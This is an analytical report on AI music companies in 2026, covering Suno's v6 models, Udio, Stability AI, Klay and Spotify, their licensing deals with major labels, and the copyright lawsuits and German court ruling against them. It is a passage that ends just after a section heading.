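ElevenLabs says it trained its music models on cleared material from the start. Suno trained on tens of millions of recordings without licences from the major labels, and began signing licences in November 2025, seventeen months after those labels sued it. Universal announced its agreement with ElevenLabs on 10 September 2026, the day after Suno released its first licensed models, and eight days later it sued Suno for a second time.

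### Warner settles, then BMG and Believe sign

Warner ended its part of the 2024 lawsuit by becoming Suno's partner. According to Barchart's *Warner Music Group and Suno forge groundbreaking partnership*, Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, said artists and songwriters would decide whether new AI songs could use their compositions, voices, names and likenesses. He did not include training in that list. A Warner singer could apparently stop Suno's users from imitating her voice, but she might not be able to keep her recordings out of the training data.

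Suno promised to launch better, licensed models and to retire its existing ones. Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026) reports that Suno agreed to build the new models on fully licensed material. Green reports that the deal also protects Suno from damages for its past use of Warner's music, as a settlement normally would. The deal's other terms are private. Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Sony seek to add 61000 copyrighted works to Suno lawsuit* reports that Warner's companies formally left the lawsuit in January 2026 and that Universal's and Sony's licensing talks with Suno had stalled.

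Downloads are probably part of the reason. Suno has committed to watermarking and audio fingerprinting and now caps how many songs subscribers can download each month, but it has refused to become a closed platform. In February 2026 its chief music officer, Paul Sinclair, argued for "open studios, not walled gardens", while Universal has pushed for closed platforms.

BMG also signed a licence with Suno in August 2026, according to Music Week's *Suno rolls out new generation of AI music models*, and Believe announced its own deal with Suno on 8 September. In April Believe had blocked the distribution of music made with Suno, at about the time it confirmed its licence with ElevenLabs. Suno songs can now qualify for distribution through Believe and TuneCore again, so any advantage this gave ElevenLabs over Suno lasted little more than four months.

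### What Suno says went into v6

Suno released its licensed models, the v6 family, on 9 September 2026. Paying subscribers get v6 and the less predictable v6-wild, and everyone gets the faster v6-mini. Suno is withdrawing its older models from use as v6 rolls out. It doesn't appear to have said whether it will delete them, and it may have to keep them for now because they are evidence in a lawsuit.

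In Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models in partnership with WMG, BMG* (2026), Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, said that Suno had trained v6 "entirely from scratch" on different data from its predecessors, combining licensed music, user data and what the team had learned from earlier work. He also said the data "doesn't include data from Universal or Sony".

Press accounts differ on whose recordings the models were trained on at launch. MusicRadar's *Suno has rebuilt its AI music models from scratch with licensed music* lists both Warner's and BMG's catalogues. But Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026), which draws on an interview with Brody, lists only Warner's and reports that Suno was still adding music from BMG and from participating Believe artists. Suno also told Music Business Worldwide that it had begun adding BMG's music.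 So the licensed material in v6 at launch was probably mostly or entirely Warner recordings, even though Suno credits all three companies with helping to develop it. Constantin (2026) notes in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* that Suno hasn't disclosed which catalogues it used, how much music they supplied or how the training worked.

Brody said Warner "has basically figured out which music to hand over" for training. Neither Warner nor Suno appears to have explained whether Warner consulted its artists first. When Warner settled, it promised them "full control" over how AI-generated tracks use their voices and music, according to Engadget's *Suno trained its v6 AI music models with help from Warner*. Warner could keep that promise and still choose the training data itself if "use" means only what listeners can hear in a finished track.

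Suno also doesn't seem to have said what it does about songs with several owners, which ElevenLabs' early licences excluded.

The user data is the most disputed ingredient. Suno generates two versions of each song a user requests and records signs of which one the user prefers. It told Music Business Worldwide that "user data" means these preferences, not audio that users upload. That explanation does not address the songs Suno generates, which its terms of service give it a perpetual licence to use to improve its models.

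### Revenue now, artists' choices later

Suno has shared part of its revenue with its partners since v6 launched, and each partner decides how to distribute the money. Kyncl told Warner's staff that artists and songwriters would share in what Suno earns from its subscribers. MusicRadar reports that neither Warner nor BMG has disclosed how much an individual will get or how they will calculate it. A Warner artist therefore can't yet tell whether Suno's use of her recordings affects her share. By contrast, the broad method is known for the pool that ElevenLabs and Kobalt set up.

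The products that artists can opt into don't exist yet, at least not at scale. In *Introducing v6*, Suno's cofounder and chief executive, Mikey Shulman (2026), promised "opt-in experiences built around individual artists", who would be paid for taking part, but he gave no date. Brody calls this the second phase of the partnerships. The singer-songwriter Ali Gatie is already testing the idea by letting fans change the lyrics and production of his songs. Otherwise, Suno still blocks prompts that directly ask for a song resembling a known artist or track.

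This second phase sounds a lot like the fan platform that Universal and ElevenLabs are planning. Both would let fans rework music by artists who have agreed to it. The main difference is that Suno would add remixing to a service whose paying subscribers can already take songs elsewhere, while ElevenLabs will offer Universal's music in a separate product.

Suno's subscribers may have fewer rights to remixes than to original songs. Brody said paying subscribers own the original songs they generate, but that some ownership rights would differ for songs derived from an artist's work. Even for originals, Suno doesn't guarantee that any copyright exists. Suno also warns in its terms that rights holders may be entitled to collect revenue when users distribute songs on other platforms, but it doesn't specify which rights holders or how much.

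### The first lawsuit gains a piracy claim

None of these licences covers Universal or Sony. Their original case against Suno, filed in June 2024, now concerns 560 recordings, down from 662, presumably because Warner is no longer a plaintiff. The labels had to choose examples because Suno wouldn't reveal what it had trained on, although it conceded in 2024 that its tens of millions of recordings presumably included the labels' work.

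In May 2025, Suno told the labels that it had downloaded audio from YouTube with the free tools YT-DL and YT-DLP. The labels call this stream ripping, which means saving a permanent copy of audio that a site offers only for streaming. In September 2025, they asked to add a claim to their case that Suno had broken section 1201(a) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits bypassing a technological lock on access to a copyrighted work.

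The alleged lock is YouTube's "rolling cipher". The labels say it encrypts the address of the underlying media file, so a listener can hear a song without reaching the file. Suno replied that the cipher controls copying rather than access, because anyone can play a YouTube video for free. It argued that section 1201(a) forbids breaking access controls but not copy controls.

On 18 August 2026 Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV let the labels add the claim, finding it plausible without deciding whether it was true. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube* (2026), he wrote that it wasn't yet clear whether the two tools bypassed the cipher or reached the audio by authorised means. The labels filed their amended complaint on 25 August. In its answer on 1 September, Suno admitted using YT-DLP to get training data from YouTube but questioned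 whether the labels were entitled to sue over it.

The new claim could bring up to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, or $1.4 million if Suno bypassed the cipher once for each of the 560 recordings. The maximum for copyright infringement is $84 million. The new claim's main value to the labels is probably in helping to establish Suno's liability. Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony file amended Suno lawsuit* (2026) suggests that the allegations may make it easier to defeat Suno's fair use defence. A judge might also excuse the training and still hold Suno liable for how it obtained the files. In a similar case, the AI company Anthropic won a ruling that training on books was fair use but agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated copies.

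### A second lawsuit over 60,202 recordings

The labels had also asked to expand the first case. Once they could examine Suno's training data, they used a service called Audible Magic to compare it with the fingerprints of known recordings, and identified 61,026 more tracks. Saylor refused to add them and suggested a separate lawsuit. He agreed that "the magnitude of the alleged infringement is not a defense", but he thought so many extra works would complicate and delay the case, and that Suno was entitled to a timely decision on fair use.

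The labels followed the suggestion and filed a second suit on 18 September. The complaint lists 60,202 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026), and the same judge has the case.

| | First lawsuit | Second lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | June 2024 | 18 September 2026 |
| Recordings | 560 | 60,202 |
| Maximum damages for infringement | $84 million | About $9 billion |
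| Stream-ripping claim | Added in August 2026 | Included from the start |
| Models released when the labels sued | Older models only | Older models and v6 |
| Next step | Motions for judgment due by 22 June 2027 | Ruling on Suno's request for a pause |

The $9 billion figure exceeds Suno's June 2026 valuation of $5.4 billion, but Suno would owe that much only if it were found to have infringed every recording wilfully and the court awarded the maximum for each. US law allows awards as low as $750 per work for ordinary infringement, which would total about $45 million. Such a wide range gives both sides a strong reason to settle before a jury decides the amount.

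### How the labels connect v6 to the old recordings

Universal and Sony call v6 "the fruit of the same poisoned tree", as quoted in *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell* (Schwarzkopp, 2026). They argue that Suno's older models absorbed the value of their recordings and passed it into the songs those models generated, which Suno then used to train v6. This argument doesn't require them to show that Suno trained v6 on the recordings directly.

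Suppose an older model learned from unlicensed copies of Ines's track and many others like it. A user asks for a sad waltz with a female singer, the model generates two versions, and the user keeps the second. If Suno trains v6 on that version, v6 can learn some of what the older model learned from Ines's track without processing her recording.

The labels allege that Suno did this through knowledge distillation, which trains a new model to reproduce what an older one learned to do. They also object to Suno's use of preference signals, the records of which version of a piece a user liked. These records contain no music, but engineers usually need the audio too, because a model has to process both versions to learn why people preferred one over the other. An older Suno model generated that audio.

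The labels can use Suno's own statements as evidence. According to Schwarzkopp, Shulman said on a Billboard podcast that v6 builds on the outputs, experience and user data of earlier versions. He may have meant that Suno trained v6 on the generated songs, or only that his team learned from them. Begeek's *Suno pensait avoir blindé son IA musicale, Sony et UMG ripostent* (2026) reports that, after the labels sued, Suno said it had trained v6 on licensed content, its community's creations and preferences, and its team's accumulated work. If "creations" means songs that users made with older models, Suno has confirmed a central part of the labels' account.

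Brody's claim that Suno trained v6 from scratch doesn't contradict this. Training from scratch means starting with random weights instead of an existing model's, but the training data can still include an older model's songs. When asked how v6 could improve without Universal's and Sony's recordings, Brody also credited much of its quality to technical advances and tuning based on users' preferences. That is a reasonable answer for customers, but it may help the labels in court, because users formed those preferences while listening to the older models' output.

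The legal side of the argument looks weaker. In criminal cases, courts exclude evidence that police found through an illegal search, known as "fruit of the poisonous tree". Copyright law has no settled rule that everything derived from an unlawful copy is unlawful. Under section 114(b), a recording's owner also can't object to new sounds that merely resemble it. If the waltz contains none of Ines's sounds, it is hard to say what Suno copied from her when it trained v6.

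The labels could respond by showing that some of the songs used to train v6 contain recognisable pieces of their recordings, which would make v6's training another act of copying. Or they could persuade the judge that an order to stop using the recordings is worthless if Suno can keep the recordings' value by training a successor model. Both arguments would need evidence about v6's training data, which Suno hasn't published.

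The second lawsuit doesn't depend on this argument. The labels also claim damages for the copying done to build the older models, and retiring those models doesn't undo that copying. But Suno now sells v6, so the argument could decide whether the labels can disrupt its current business or only collect damages for past copying.

### Suno's answer and its request for a pause

Suno called the new lawsuit wrong on the facts and the law. In its formal answer, filed on 20 October, it again admitted using YT-DLP to take training audio from YouTube. It denied that this was unlawful and said it didn't know whether the labels owned all 60,202 recordings.

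According to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026), Suno's main defence is fair use, again on the ground that the public never encounters the training copies. Suno also accuses the labels of copyright misuse by using their copyrights to extend a monopoly over music. If the judge agreed, he could refuse to enforce the copyrights until the misuse stopped. Other defences could reduce the damages even if fair use fails. For example, Suno argues that some copyright registrations are invalid, some claims came too late, and any infringement was innocent.

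On 30 October Suno asked Saylor to pause the second case until he rules on fair use in the first. It argued that the two cases share the same claims, facts and defences, so a ruling on 560 recordings could settle most of the dispute over the other 60,202. In August, Saylor had raised the possibility of a pause. No decision on the request seems to have been made public by early December 2026.

A pause would make sense for the older models, since Suno seems to have obtained and used the recordings in much the same way in both cases. It makes less sense for v6, because the labels amended the first complaint two weeks before v6 came out, and a ruling in that case may not settle whether Suno can lawfully train a new model on an old one's songs. A pause could let Suno keep selling v6 well into 2027 before any US judge considers that question.

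### Fair use remains undecided

Saylor expects his ruling on fair use to resolve most of the first case, but it looks unlikely before the second half of 2027 under the new schedule he set on the day Suno requested the pause. The two sides had until 20 November to gather facts about the stream-ripping claim, their first expert reports are due on 28 January 2027, and motions asking him to decide the case without a trial are due by 22 June, according to PayAuthors.

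Suno relies on two rulings that favoured Anthropic and Meta, which had trained their AI on books. Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future* points out that this reasoning may not transfer to music. The judge in Anthropic's case stressed that the output of the company's chatbot didn't resemble the authors' books, but Universal and Sony argue that Suno's output competes directly with the recordings it was trained on.

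The labels also rely on the theory of market dilution, that AI can harm existing music by producing so many new songs that each older one loses value, even if no new song copies an old one. As evidence, they cite a report by the streaming service Deezer that AI-generated tracks made up more than half of its daily uploads in July 2026. That figure doesn't measure how much people listen to those tracks, so the labels will need better evidence of lost plays or income. Suno expects the first case to test the theory.

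The labels also use Suno's licences against it, citing its deals with Warner, BMG and Believe to show that a market for AI music licences exists. If there is such a market, a company that trains on music without paying deprives rights holders of fees they could have earned, which counts against fair use. Suno could answer that a licence signed to end a lawsuit shows only that litigation is expensive. The cost of litigation may explain Warner's deal, but BMG and Believe were not plaintiffs in the majors' case.

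Brody's description of the partnerships suits this defence. He told Axios that the real purpose of the Warner deal was to build new products with artists and labels, and that it was wrong to see it as "a deal about the data". That may simply be how Suno sees its business. But if Suno is mainly paying for cooperation on products, its licences are weaker evidence of a market for training data.

### GEMA's win in Munich

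Suno has already lost in Germany, where the Munich Regional Court ruled on 31 July 2026 for GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and publishers. The court found that Suno had unlawfully used copyrighted compositions to train its models. GEMA's examples included Alphaville's "Forever Young", Lou Bega's "Mambo No. 5" and Boney M's "Daddy Cool". The court ordered Suno to disclose what it earned from the infringement, so that Suno can then pay damages.

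Suno argued that its model had only learned patterns and stored no songs. The court rejected this because GEMA had shown that suitable prompts could make the software reproduce the songs. European law allows some copying for text and data mining, the computer analysis of large amounts of material. According to Green, the court held that this exception covers temporary copies made for analysis but doesn't let a company build a model that memorises songs and can reproduce them.

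GEMA had an advantage that Universal and Sony lack in the US. It was enforcing rights in songs, and a generated performance can infringe those rights even when every sound in it is new.

Training its models in the US didn't protect Suno, because people could use the software in Germany. Schwarzkopp reports that the court also rejected Suno's fair use argument. Suno said the judges had misunderstood its technology and US law, and that it was considering an appeal. No appeal appears to have become public as of early December 2026. American judges don't have to follow the decision, and Saylor will apply US law to the facts of his own case.

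The judgment also came nearly six weeks before v6, so GEMA's evidence must have come from older models. The new models may be less likely to reproduce songs like "Daddy Cool", particularly if those songs weren't in the licensed data, but only testing would show whether they are.

Suno's deals with record companies haven't ended its disputes over songwriters' rights. GEMA's Danish counterpart, Koda, sued Suno in November 2025, and its Canadian counterpart, SOCAN, filed a claim on 2 September 2026. In the US, the publisher Round Hill Music sued Suno and the data-scraping company Bright Data on 17 August, seeking damages that it says could exceed $1 billion. Round Hill says it does not intend to settle.

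## What have Stability AI, Udio, Klay and Spotify agreed with the labels?

Suno's deal with Warner ended a lawsuit, and so did Udio's deals with Universal and Warner. But as Manatt points out, Universal had no case pending against Stability AI when the two became partners.

### Stability AI's alliances cover development, not catalogues

On 30 October 2025, Stability AI (2025) announced an alliance with Universal to make professional tools for artists, producers and songwriters. Stability AI's researchers are to work with Universal's artists to learn what they need and explore new ways to record and compose. The companies named no product and gave no date. On 19 November, Stability AI (2025) announced a similar collaboration with Warner, promising "new pathways for revenue" without explaining where the revenue would come from.

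The companies did not announce a licence to the label's catalogue in either case. Only a day before the Stability AI announcement, Universal Music Group and Udio (2025) had announced "new license agreements for recorded music and publishing". If Universal had also licensed its recordings to Stability AI, it would have had little reason not to say so. The partners did promise "fully licensed" tools, but they could build those with music licensed from somebody else.

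Both alliances appear to cover only joint development, based on the public evidence. The private contracts could include a catalogue licence, or the parties could agree to one later, when a product needs it.

### What went into Stable Audio 3.0

Stability AI's next music release contained no major-label catalogue that anyone has identified. The company launched Stable Audio 3.0, a family of four models, on 20 May 2026. In the technical report *Stable Audio 3*, Evans, Parker and colleagues (2026) list two sources of training data:

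- 806,284 pieces of audio licensed from AudioSparx, a library of music, instrument sounds and sound effects
- about 472,600 recordings from Freesound, a site where people share audio under Creative Commons licences

A Creative Commons licence lets anyone reuse a work on stated conditions, without asking or paying. More than half of the Freesound recordings carry the most permissive version, which doesn't require a credit. Some uploaders share music they don't own, so the researchers used software to flag any Freesound recording that seemed to contain at least 30 seconds of music. They sent the flagged recordings to an outside company that detects copyrighted material, and removed the material it found.

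Stability AI describes the family as "trained on fully licensed data", which is accurate if a free public licence counts. It didn't need to pay for the Freesound recordings, though a reader might take the phrase to mean that it paid for everything. Still, it has disclosed far more about the family than Suno has about v6. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) finds that only a minority of music systems have documented training sources and licences.

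The four models differ mainly in size and in what they can make:

| Model | Output | Longest track | Weights in the generator | Can anyone download it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Music | 2 min | 459 million | Yes |
| Small SFX | Sound effects | 2 min | 459 million | Yes |
| Medium | Music and sound effects | 6 min 20 s | 1.4 billion | Yes |
| Large | Music and sound effects | 6 min 20 s | 2.7 billion | No |

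All four work on compressed audio. A digital stereo track contains 44,100 measurements per second for each channel, which is a lot for a model to generate directly. So Stability AI first trained a separate network, called an autoencoder, to compress each second into about 11 lists of 256 numbers and then rebuild the sound from them. The generator starts with random numbers in this compressed form and turns them, in eight steps, into something that fits the user's description and requested length. The autoencoder then converts the result into audio. The large model makes a track of more than six minutes in under two seconds on a powerful data-centre chip.

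A user can also give the software an existing recording and mark a section, which the model replaces with new audio that fits what comes before and after. Ines could replace four bars of her own demo this way even if Stability AI had never trained on her music.

Evans and colleagues report state-of-the-art results for instrumental music and sound effects. The models aren't designed to sing, so they don't compete directly with Suno or Eleven Music for someone who wants a finished pop song. They are closer to a tool for a producer who needs a bass line, and Stability AI sells them that way, including as a plugin for music software that producers already use.

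### What open weights allow

A model has open weights when anyone can download the values that training produced. Users can then run the model on their own computers, even offline. The small model works on a MacBook Pro. Users can also adapt a downloaded model to their own music. Marshall's *Meet Stable Audio 3.0*, written for Stability AI, recommends doing this with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra values and leaves the original model unchanged. A composer with 200 pieces could use it to push the model towards their own style without uploading the pieces anywhere.

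Users own what they make and may sell it. Organisations with more than $1 million in annual revenue need a paid licence. Stability AI offers those customers indemnification, a promise to cover certain legal costs if somebody sues them over the output.

None of this is possible on a closed platform, which gives rights holders controls that they lose with open weights. Udio can log each use of a song, block certain requests and withdraw a track if the artist changes their mind. Once someone has downloaded Stable Audio 3.0 Medium, Stability AI can't see what they generate or take the model back. A user could train it on copies of Ines's albums to imitate her band, and she and Universal might never find out. Evans and colleagues' claim that artists can use the models "without legal concerns" is plausible only for the models as released, not for a copy that a user has trained on somebody else's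 records.

Universal has pushed hard for closed platforms, so it would be surprising if it let Stability AI train an open-weights model on its recordings. Marshall says Stability AI is already building its next generation of licensed models for professionals. If the company does train a model on major-label music, that model will more likely stay on its own or its customers' servers, as Large does.

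### All three majors buy shares

On 25 August 2026 Stability AI (2026) announced that it had raised $76 million from investors including Universal, Warner, Sony and the games publisher Electronic Arts. This brought its total funding since Prem Akkaraju became chief executive in June 2024 to $232 million.

A label's shares in Stability AI don't give the company the right to use any recordings. The label pays Stability AI for the shares and gets part of the business. AI companies get permission to use music by paying labels for a licence.

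The returns differ too. Suppose a label pays $5 million for 1% of an AI company. If a buyer later takes over the company for $2 billion, the label's shares are worth $20 million, provided the company hasn't issued new ones since. If the company fails, the label loses its $5 million. Neither result depends on how often anyone used Ines's track, so there is no obvious way to work out her share. Under a licence that pays five cents per remix, 200,000 remixes of "The Last Tram to Elsmere" would bring in $10,000, and everybody could see which track had earned it.

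Owning shares can also complicate later negotiations. A label that licenses music to a company it partly owns benefits somewhat from a low fee, because the company keeps more money and its shares may rise. The label's artists would usually prefer a high fee. This conflict is probably small at Stability AI for now, since the release names 11 investors in the round, who invested about $7 million each on average. Neither the labels' individual stakes nor the company's valuation is public.

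The Next Web's *Stability AI raises $76mn from Universal, Warner, Sony Music and EA* notes that Sony had announced no partnership comparable to Universal's or Warner's, and Stability AI listed it as an investor but not as a strategic partner. Sony had sued Udio for the second time five weeks earlier. It evidently doesn't object to AI music companies in general, and Stability AI was an easy one for it to back because it trained on licensed audio. Stability AI still faces copyright claims in other parts of its business, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal, Sony, Warner join $76M funding round in Stability AI*.

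### Udio gives up downloads and plans a fan app

Stability AI makes tools for people who produce music. Udio, Klay and Spotify are closer to the planned fan platform because they want listeners to play with songs they already know.

Udio's agreement with Universal in October 2025 combined a payment to settle the lawsuit with licences for a new subscription service. According to PPC Land, Udio kept its existing product running as a closed platform while it built that service, with filters and with fingerprinting to identify tracks. Warner settled with Udio the following month, on 19 November according to Sacra's *Udio Collapses Music Supply Chain*, which describes a service for remixes, covers and new songs in which artists opt in and receive credit and payment. Udio has since signed with Merlin, Kobalt, Believe and the American music publishers' trade body.

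The best account of the new service comes from Cherie Hu, who founded the research firm Water & Music. She obtained a recording of a private webinar that Udio and Kobalt held for Kobalt's members on 30 April 2026. As Hu reports in *A scoop on Udio's upcoming app, Starstruck*, Udio's chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, demonstrated a mobile app with four modes. Each needs a different mix of permissions, on top of whatever Udio needs for training:

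| Mode | What a fan could do | Whose permission matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Cover | Hear another artist's version of Ines's song | The song's publishers and the other artist |
| Reimagine | Keep her words but replace the music | Whoever controls the words, and the artist whose style the fan picks |
| Remix | Turn her recording into reggae | Her label and the song's publishers |
| Create | Write new words for her voice to sing | Ines |

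Universal and ElevenLabs have promised fans much the same things as Udio, plus mashups, but Udio has given more detail. For example, Sanchez said that whoever holds the participating artist's rights, often a label, would own any recording a fan generates. The fan pays to make the recording and listen to it inside the app.

Fans will always have to choose a specific artist and song, and each time they press "create", royalties will go to the artist, the songwriters and the other rights holders. In the pool that ElevenLabs set up with Kobalt, by contrast, a songwriter's share doesn't depend on what customers generate. Bob Bruderman, Kobalt's chief digital officer, told members that songwriters would get "significantly more" than they do from ordinary streaming, though he doesn't seem to have given a figure.

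A Kobalt member asked whether Udio could detect the influence of training songs other than the one a fan had chosen. Sanchez said that this was fundamentally difficult and perhaps impossible. So if the model learned to write a reggae bass line from Odile's records, and a fan asks for a reggae version of Ines's song, Odile earns nothing from that request under this method. She would need a separate payment for training. Researchers are working on ways to estimate how much each training recording contributed, but the two approaches discussed in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* don't give a complete account of that influence or of what creators are owed.

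Users can't take songs out of Starstruck. Udio plans to encrypt its streams, put an inaudible watermark in each track and keep a fingerprint of it. If someone records a remix through their headphone socket and uploads it elsewhere, the fingerprint should identify it. But that only helps if the distributor or streaming service checks uploads against Udio's fingerprints and blocks the matches, which Udio can't force them to do.

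### Will fans use a closed service?

Udio told Kobalt's members that Starstruck would launch later in 2026. Starstruck doesn't appear to have launched by early December, more than thirteen months after Universal signed.

Hu doubts that enough fans will want it. By her count, the top trending tracks on Udio's closed web service got only about 100 plays a month, while the top tracks on Suno regularly got more than 200,000 on Suno alone. She blames the closed platform, since people make remixes partly to post them and see how their friends react. That is probably part of the reason, but the comparison doesn't show how much it matters. Udio was also neglecting the web service, which offers generic AI songs, to work on Starstruck. Remixes of songs people love might hold their attention better, even if they can't take them off the platform.

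The evidence of demand is mixed as well. Hu cites a MIDiA Research survey which found that 6% of consumers in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia use AI music generators every month. Of those users, 68% pay for a music subscription, compared with 36% of consumers overall, and they are more than twice as likely to go to concerts. They are a promising audience, but the survey doesn't show that they would pay for another subscription to remix songs, and Hu suspects that many would lose interest between album releases and tours. Udio plans two subscription tiers, each with a monthly limit on creations, so a fan who makes remixes only when an album comes out would still have to pay for the months in between.

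### Sony keeps suing Udio

Sony is the only major label that hasn't licensed Udio, and it has two lawsuits against the company in federal court in New York. The first, which all three majors filed in June 2024, now covers 333 recordings.

In April 2026 Judge Alvin K. Hellerstein let Sony proceed with a claim that Udio had ripped audio from YouTube, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator’s Dismissal Bid* (2026). Udio had made the same argument about YouTube's protection that Suno makes in Massachusetts. Hellerstein decided only that Sony's allegations were enough for the claim to continue.

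Sony then inspected Udio's training data and used audio fingerprinting to find hundreds of thousands of its own recordings there. In May it asked to add 30,442 of them to the case. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings* reports that Hellerstein refused on 29 June because adding so many near the end of the exchange of documents would cause more disputes and a lot of extra work. But he noted that Sony could seek damages for the other recordings in a separate case.

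Sony filed that case, which is against Udio alone, on 20 July. It is separate from the second suit against Suno, which Sony and Universal filed in Massachusetts two months later. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music sues Udio again, asserting over 30,000 recordings*, Sony and nine affiliated labels list 30,117 recordings and seek up to $150,000 for each, plus up to $2,500 for every act of circumvention.

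The maximum damages for infringement are therefore about $4.5 billion, and the legal minimum, at $750 per work, is about $23 million. Complete Music Update (2026) argues that even a small chance of owing the maximum gives Udio a strong reason to negotiate a licence now. That seems right, though Sony also has reason to settle, because a startup like Udio almost certainly couldn't pay billions.

Udio admits that it took training audio from YouTube, but argues that this was fair use. Sony cites Udio's licences as evidence against it, writing that its "belated embrace of licensing" only underscores that the earlier copying was unlawful. The licences aren't strong evidence of that, since a company could sign them to stop being sued while still believing it never needed them. They do support the argument about a licensing market that the labels also make against Suno.

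Agreements with large rights holders don't protect Udio from small ones either. On 4 December 2026 Zachary Bishop, an Iowa electronic musician who performs as Zanther, sued Udio in federal court there. *Zanther sues Udio over AI song copies and stream ripping* (Boles, 2026) reports his claim that Udio copied four of his songs for training. In August 2025 he typed "Song in the style of Zanther" into Udio, and he alleges that about 30 seconds of the resulting track substantially reproduced one of his choruses. If true, this is better evidence than the labels usually have, because his prompt contained only a name and a request for style. He ran the test before Udio signed with Universal, so it doesn't show how Starstruck will behave.

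### Klay has all three majors

Klay, a startup that sought permission before customers, announced licences from Universal, Sony and Warner, including their publishing arms, in November 2025. It says it trained its generator, which it calls a large music model, only on licensed music. It plans a subscription service in which listeners rework existing songs. It is unclear whether the public can use the service yet.

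Having licences from all three majors matters most for songs with divided ownership. If a singer signed to Sony records a song whose two writers are signed to Universal's and Warner's publishing arms, Udio lacks a licence for the recording, while Klay has a licence from every company involved. The artists may still need to agree. Klay's three licences also don't solve the problem with "The Last Tram to Elsmere", because Tomas's publisher is independent.

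Klay has the broadest known set of major-label licences of any of the startups. Suno still has no licence from Universal or Sony, but it had 2 million paying subscribers by late February 2026. The comparison is a little unfair to Klay, since Suno built its audience with models that its opponents say it trained illegally. Still, it suggests that getting the labels' permission does little to help a startup attract users.

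### Spotify has the audience

In May 2026, Universal licensed Spotify for AI covers and remixes, but Spotify's tool isn't due until the first quarter of 2027. A price of $4 to $5 a month is still under consideration.

Spotify is a serious competitor because it has more than 290 million paying subscribers. If 1% of them bought the tool at that price, it would have 2.9 million customers, more than Suno had in February, and would bring in $139 million to $174 million a year before Spotify paid anyone for the music. Spotify can also put a button next to a song that somebody is already playing, while Udio or ElevenLabs would have to persuade people to install another app.

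When Spotify was still only hinting at the feature, Hu expected it to be a closed platform too. She thought this would hurt Spotify less than Udio, because people could share remixes with many of their friends without leaving the service. Spotify's limits will matter a good deal for artists, because a remix that plays beside the original can take listeners from it even if nobody can download either one.

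### What is a licence worth if rivals can get one too?

By September 2026 Universal had licensed ElevenLabs, Udio, Klay, Spotify and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026). At least four of those five companies plan to let people rework existing songs. Warner has also licensed Udio and Klay, as well as Suno.

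One view is that companies now need a Universal licence to compete, but that it gives them no advantage over other licensed companies. In an invented example, a remix service with Universal's music could make $100 million a year before paying Universal. If only one company had the licence, it might pay nearly all of that to keep it. If five equally good companies had it, they would undercut one another. If the total fell to $60 million, each would make $12 million before its licence fee. A company without a licence would make nothing, so each of the five would still pay up to $12 million a year to keep its own.

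Universal has good reasons to avoid an exclusive deal, even though on those numbers it could collect more from a single partner. Nobody knows which service fans will like, and if Universal had given Udio exclusive rights in October 2025, it would still have no finished remix service. An exclusive partner that succeeded would also gain a lot of bargaining power when the licence came up for renewal.

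Ordinary music streaming developed in much this way, with the big services offering nearly the same songs and competing on price, design and recommendations. Stability AI expects something similar for AI tools, and argued in its May launch post that artist-centric AI will win only if a licensed product is better to use than an unlicensed one. The Next Web reads this as an admission that unlicensed tools already work well enough for people to use them.

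A licence could give a company an advantage over those without one. Suno would risk a third lawsuit if it offered remixes of Universal's recordings, and a new startup would need lawyers, money and probably months of negotiation before it could offer any. Among licensed companies, the first to open a good service could also gain a lead, because its users may form habits and build playlists they don't want to abandon. ElevenLabs, Udio and Spotify had not opened their services by early December 2026, so that lead was still available.

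The licences may also differ in ways that outsiders can't see. Universal could allow voice imitation on one service and only remixes on another, or charge one company a large advance and another a share of revenue. If artists opt in service by service, two companies with almost identical Universal contracts could still offer fans very different music. A star might agree to Udio's Remix mode, for example, but refuse to let anyone use her voice on ElevenLabs' platform.

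The evidence is fairly thin, but a Universal licence will probably be mostly an entry requirement for remix services, because each service's main rivals have one too. A lasting advantage would then have to come from something Universal doesn't sell to everybody, such as Spotify's audience or a star's agreement to appear on only one service.

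## Do these deals turn lawsuit targets into paying customers?

If remix services can't operate without a Universal licence, the labels should at least gain some new customers. Angelo interpreted the ElevenLabs agreement this way in Semafor on 11 September 2026, the day after Universal announced it. According to the article's summary, such licences help turn AI music companies from "the targets of lawsuits" into buyers of music, and are also a bet that AI may seem less mysterious to fans once they can play with it.

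Both claims are fairly cautious. The shift needn't be complete for the first to be right, and a bet can lose.

### Three of the six original disputes have ended in licences

Universal, Warner and Sony all sued both Suno and Udio in June 2024. Angelo's description fits three of the six label-defendant pairs, because Udio now has licences from Universal and Warner, and Suno has one from Warner. Sony is still suing Udio, and Universal and Sony sued Suno again a week after Angelo's article appeared.

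The other companies fit this description less well. ElevenLabs became Universal's customer, but no major label appears to have sued it. Klay sought permission before it had any users. Spotify was paying the labels long before it licensed AI covers and remixes. Stability AI has no known major-label catalogue licence, and in August the labels paid it for shares.

On a more generous reading, the lawsuits also created customers among companies that the labels never had to sue. The risk of a similar suit probably influenced ElevenLabs, but the company also wants to offer remixes of famous songs. Even a complete victory for Suno on training wouldn't give ElevenLabs the right to do that.

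Axios argues that the Suno and Udio settlements proved how much legal leverage labels have over AI startups, especially when they band together. The leverage seems real, but the labels didn't settle as a group.

Labels also continue to sue some AI companies while licensing to others. In a September note to staff, Kyncl called licensing Warner's most effective way to protect its artists, but said that litigation and legislation still mattered. Axios reports that Warner and Sony had sued Anthropic the month before. Anthropic isn't a music company, so the lawsuit doesn't count against Angelo's claim.

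### What Suno might pay

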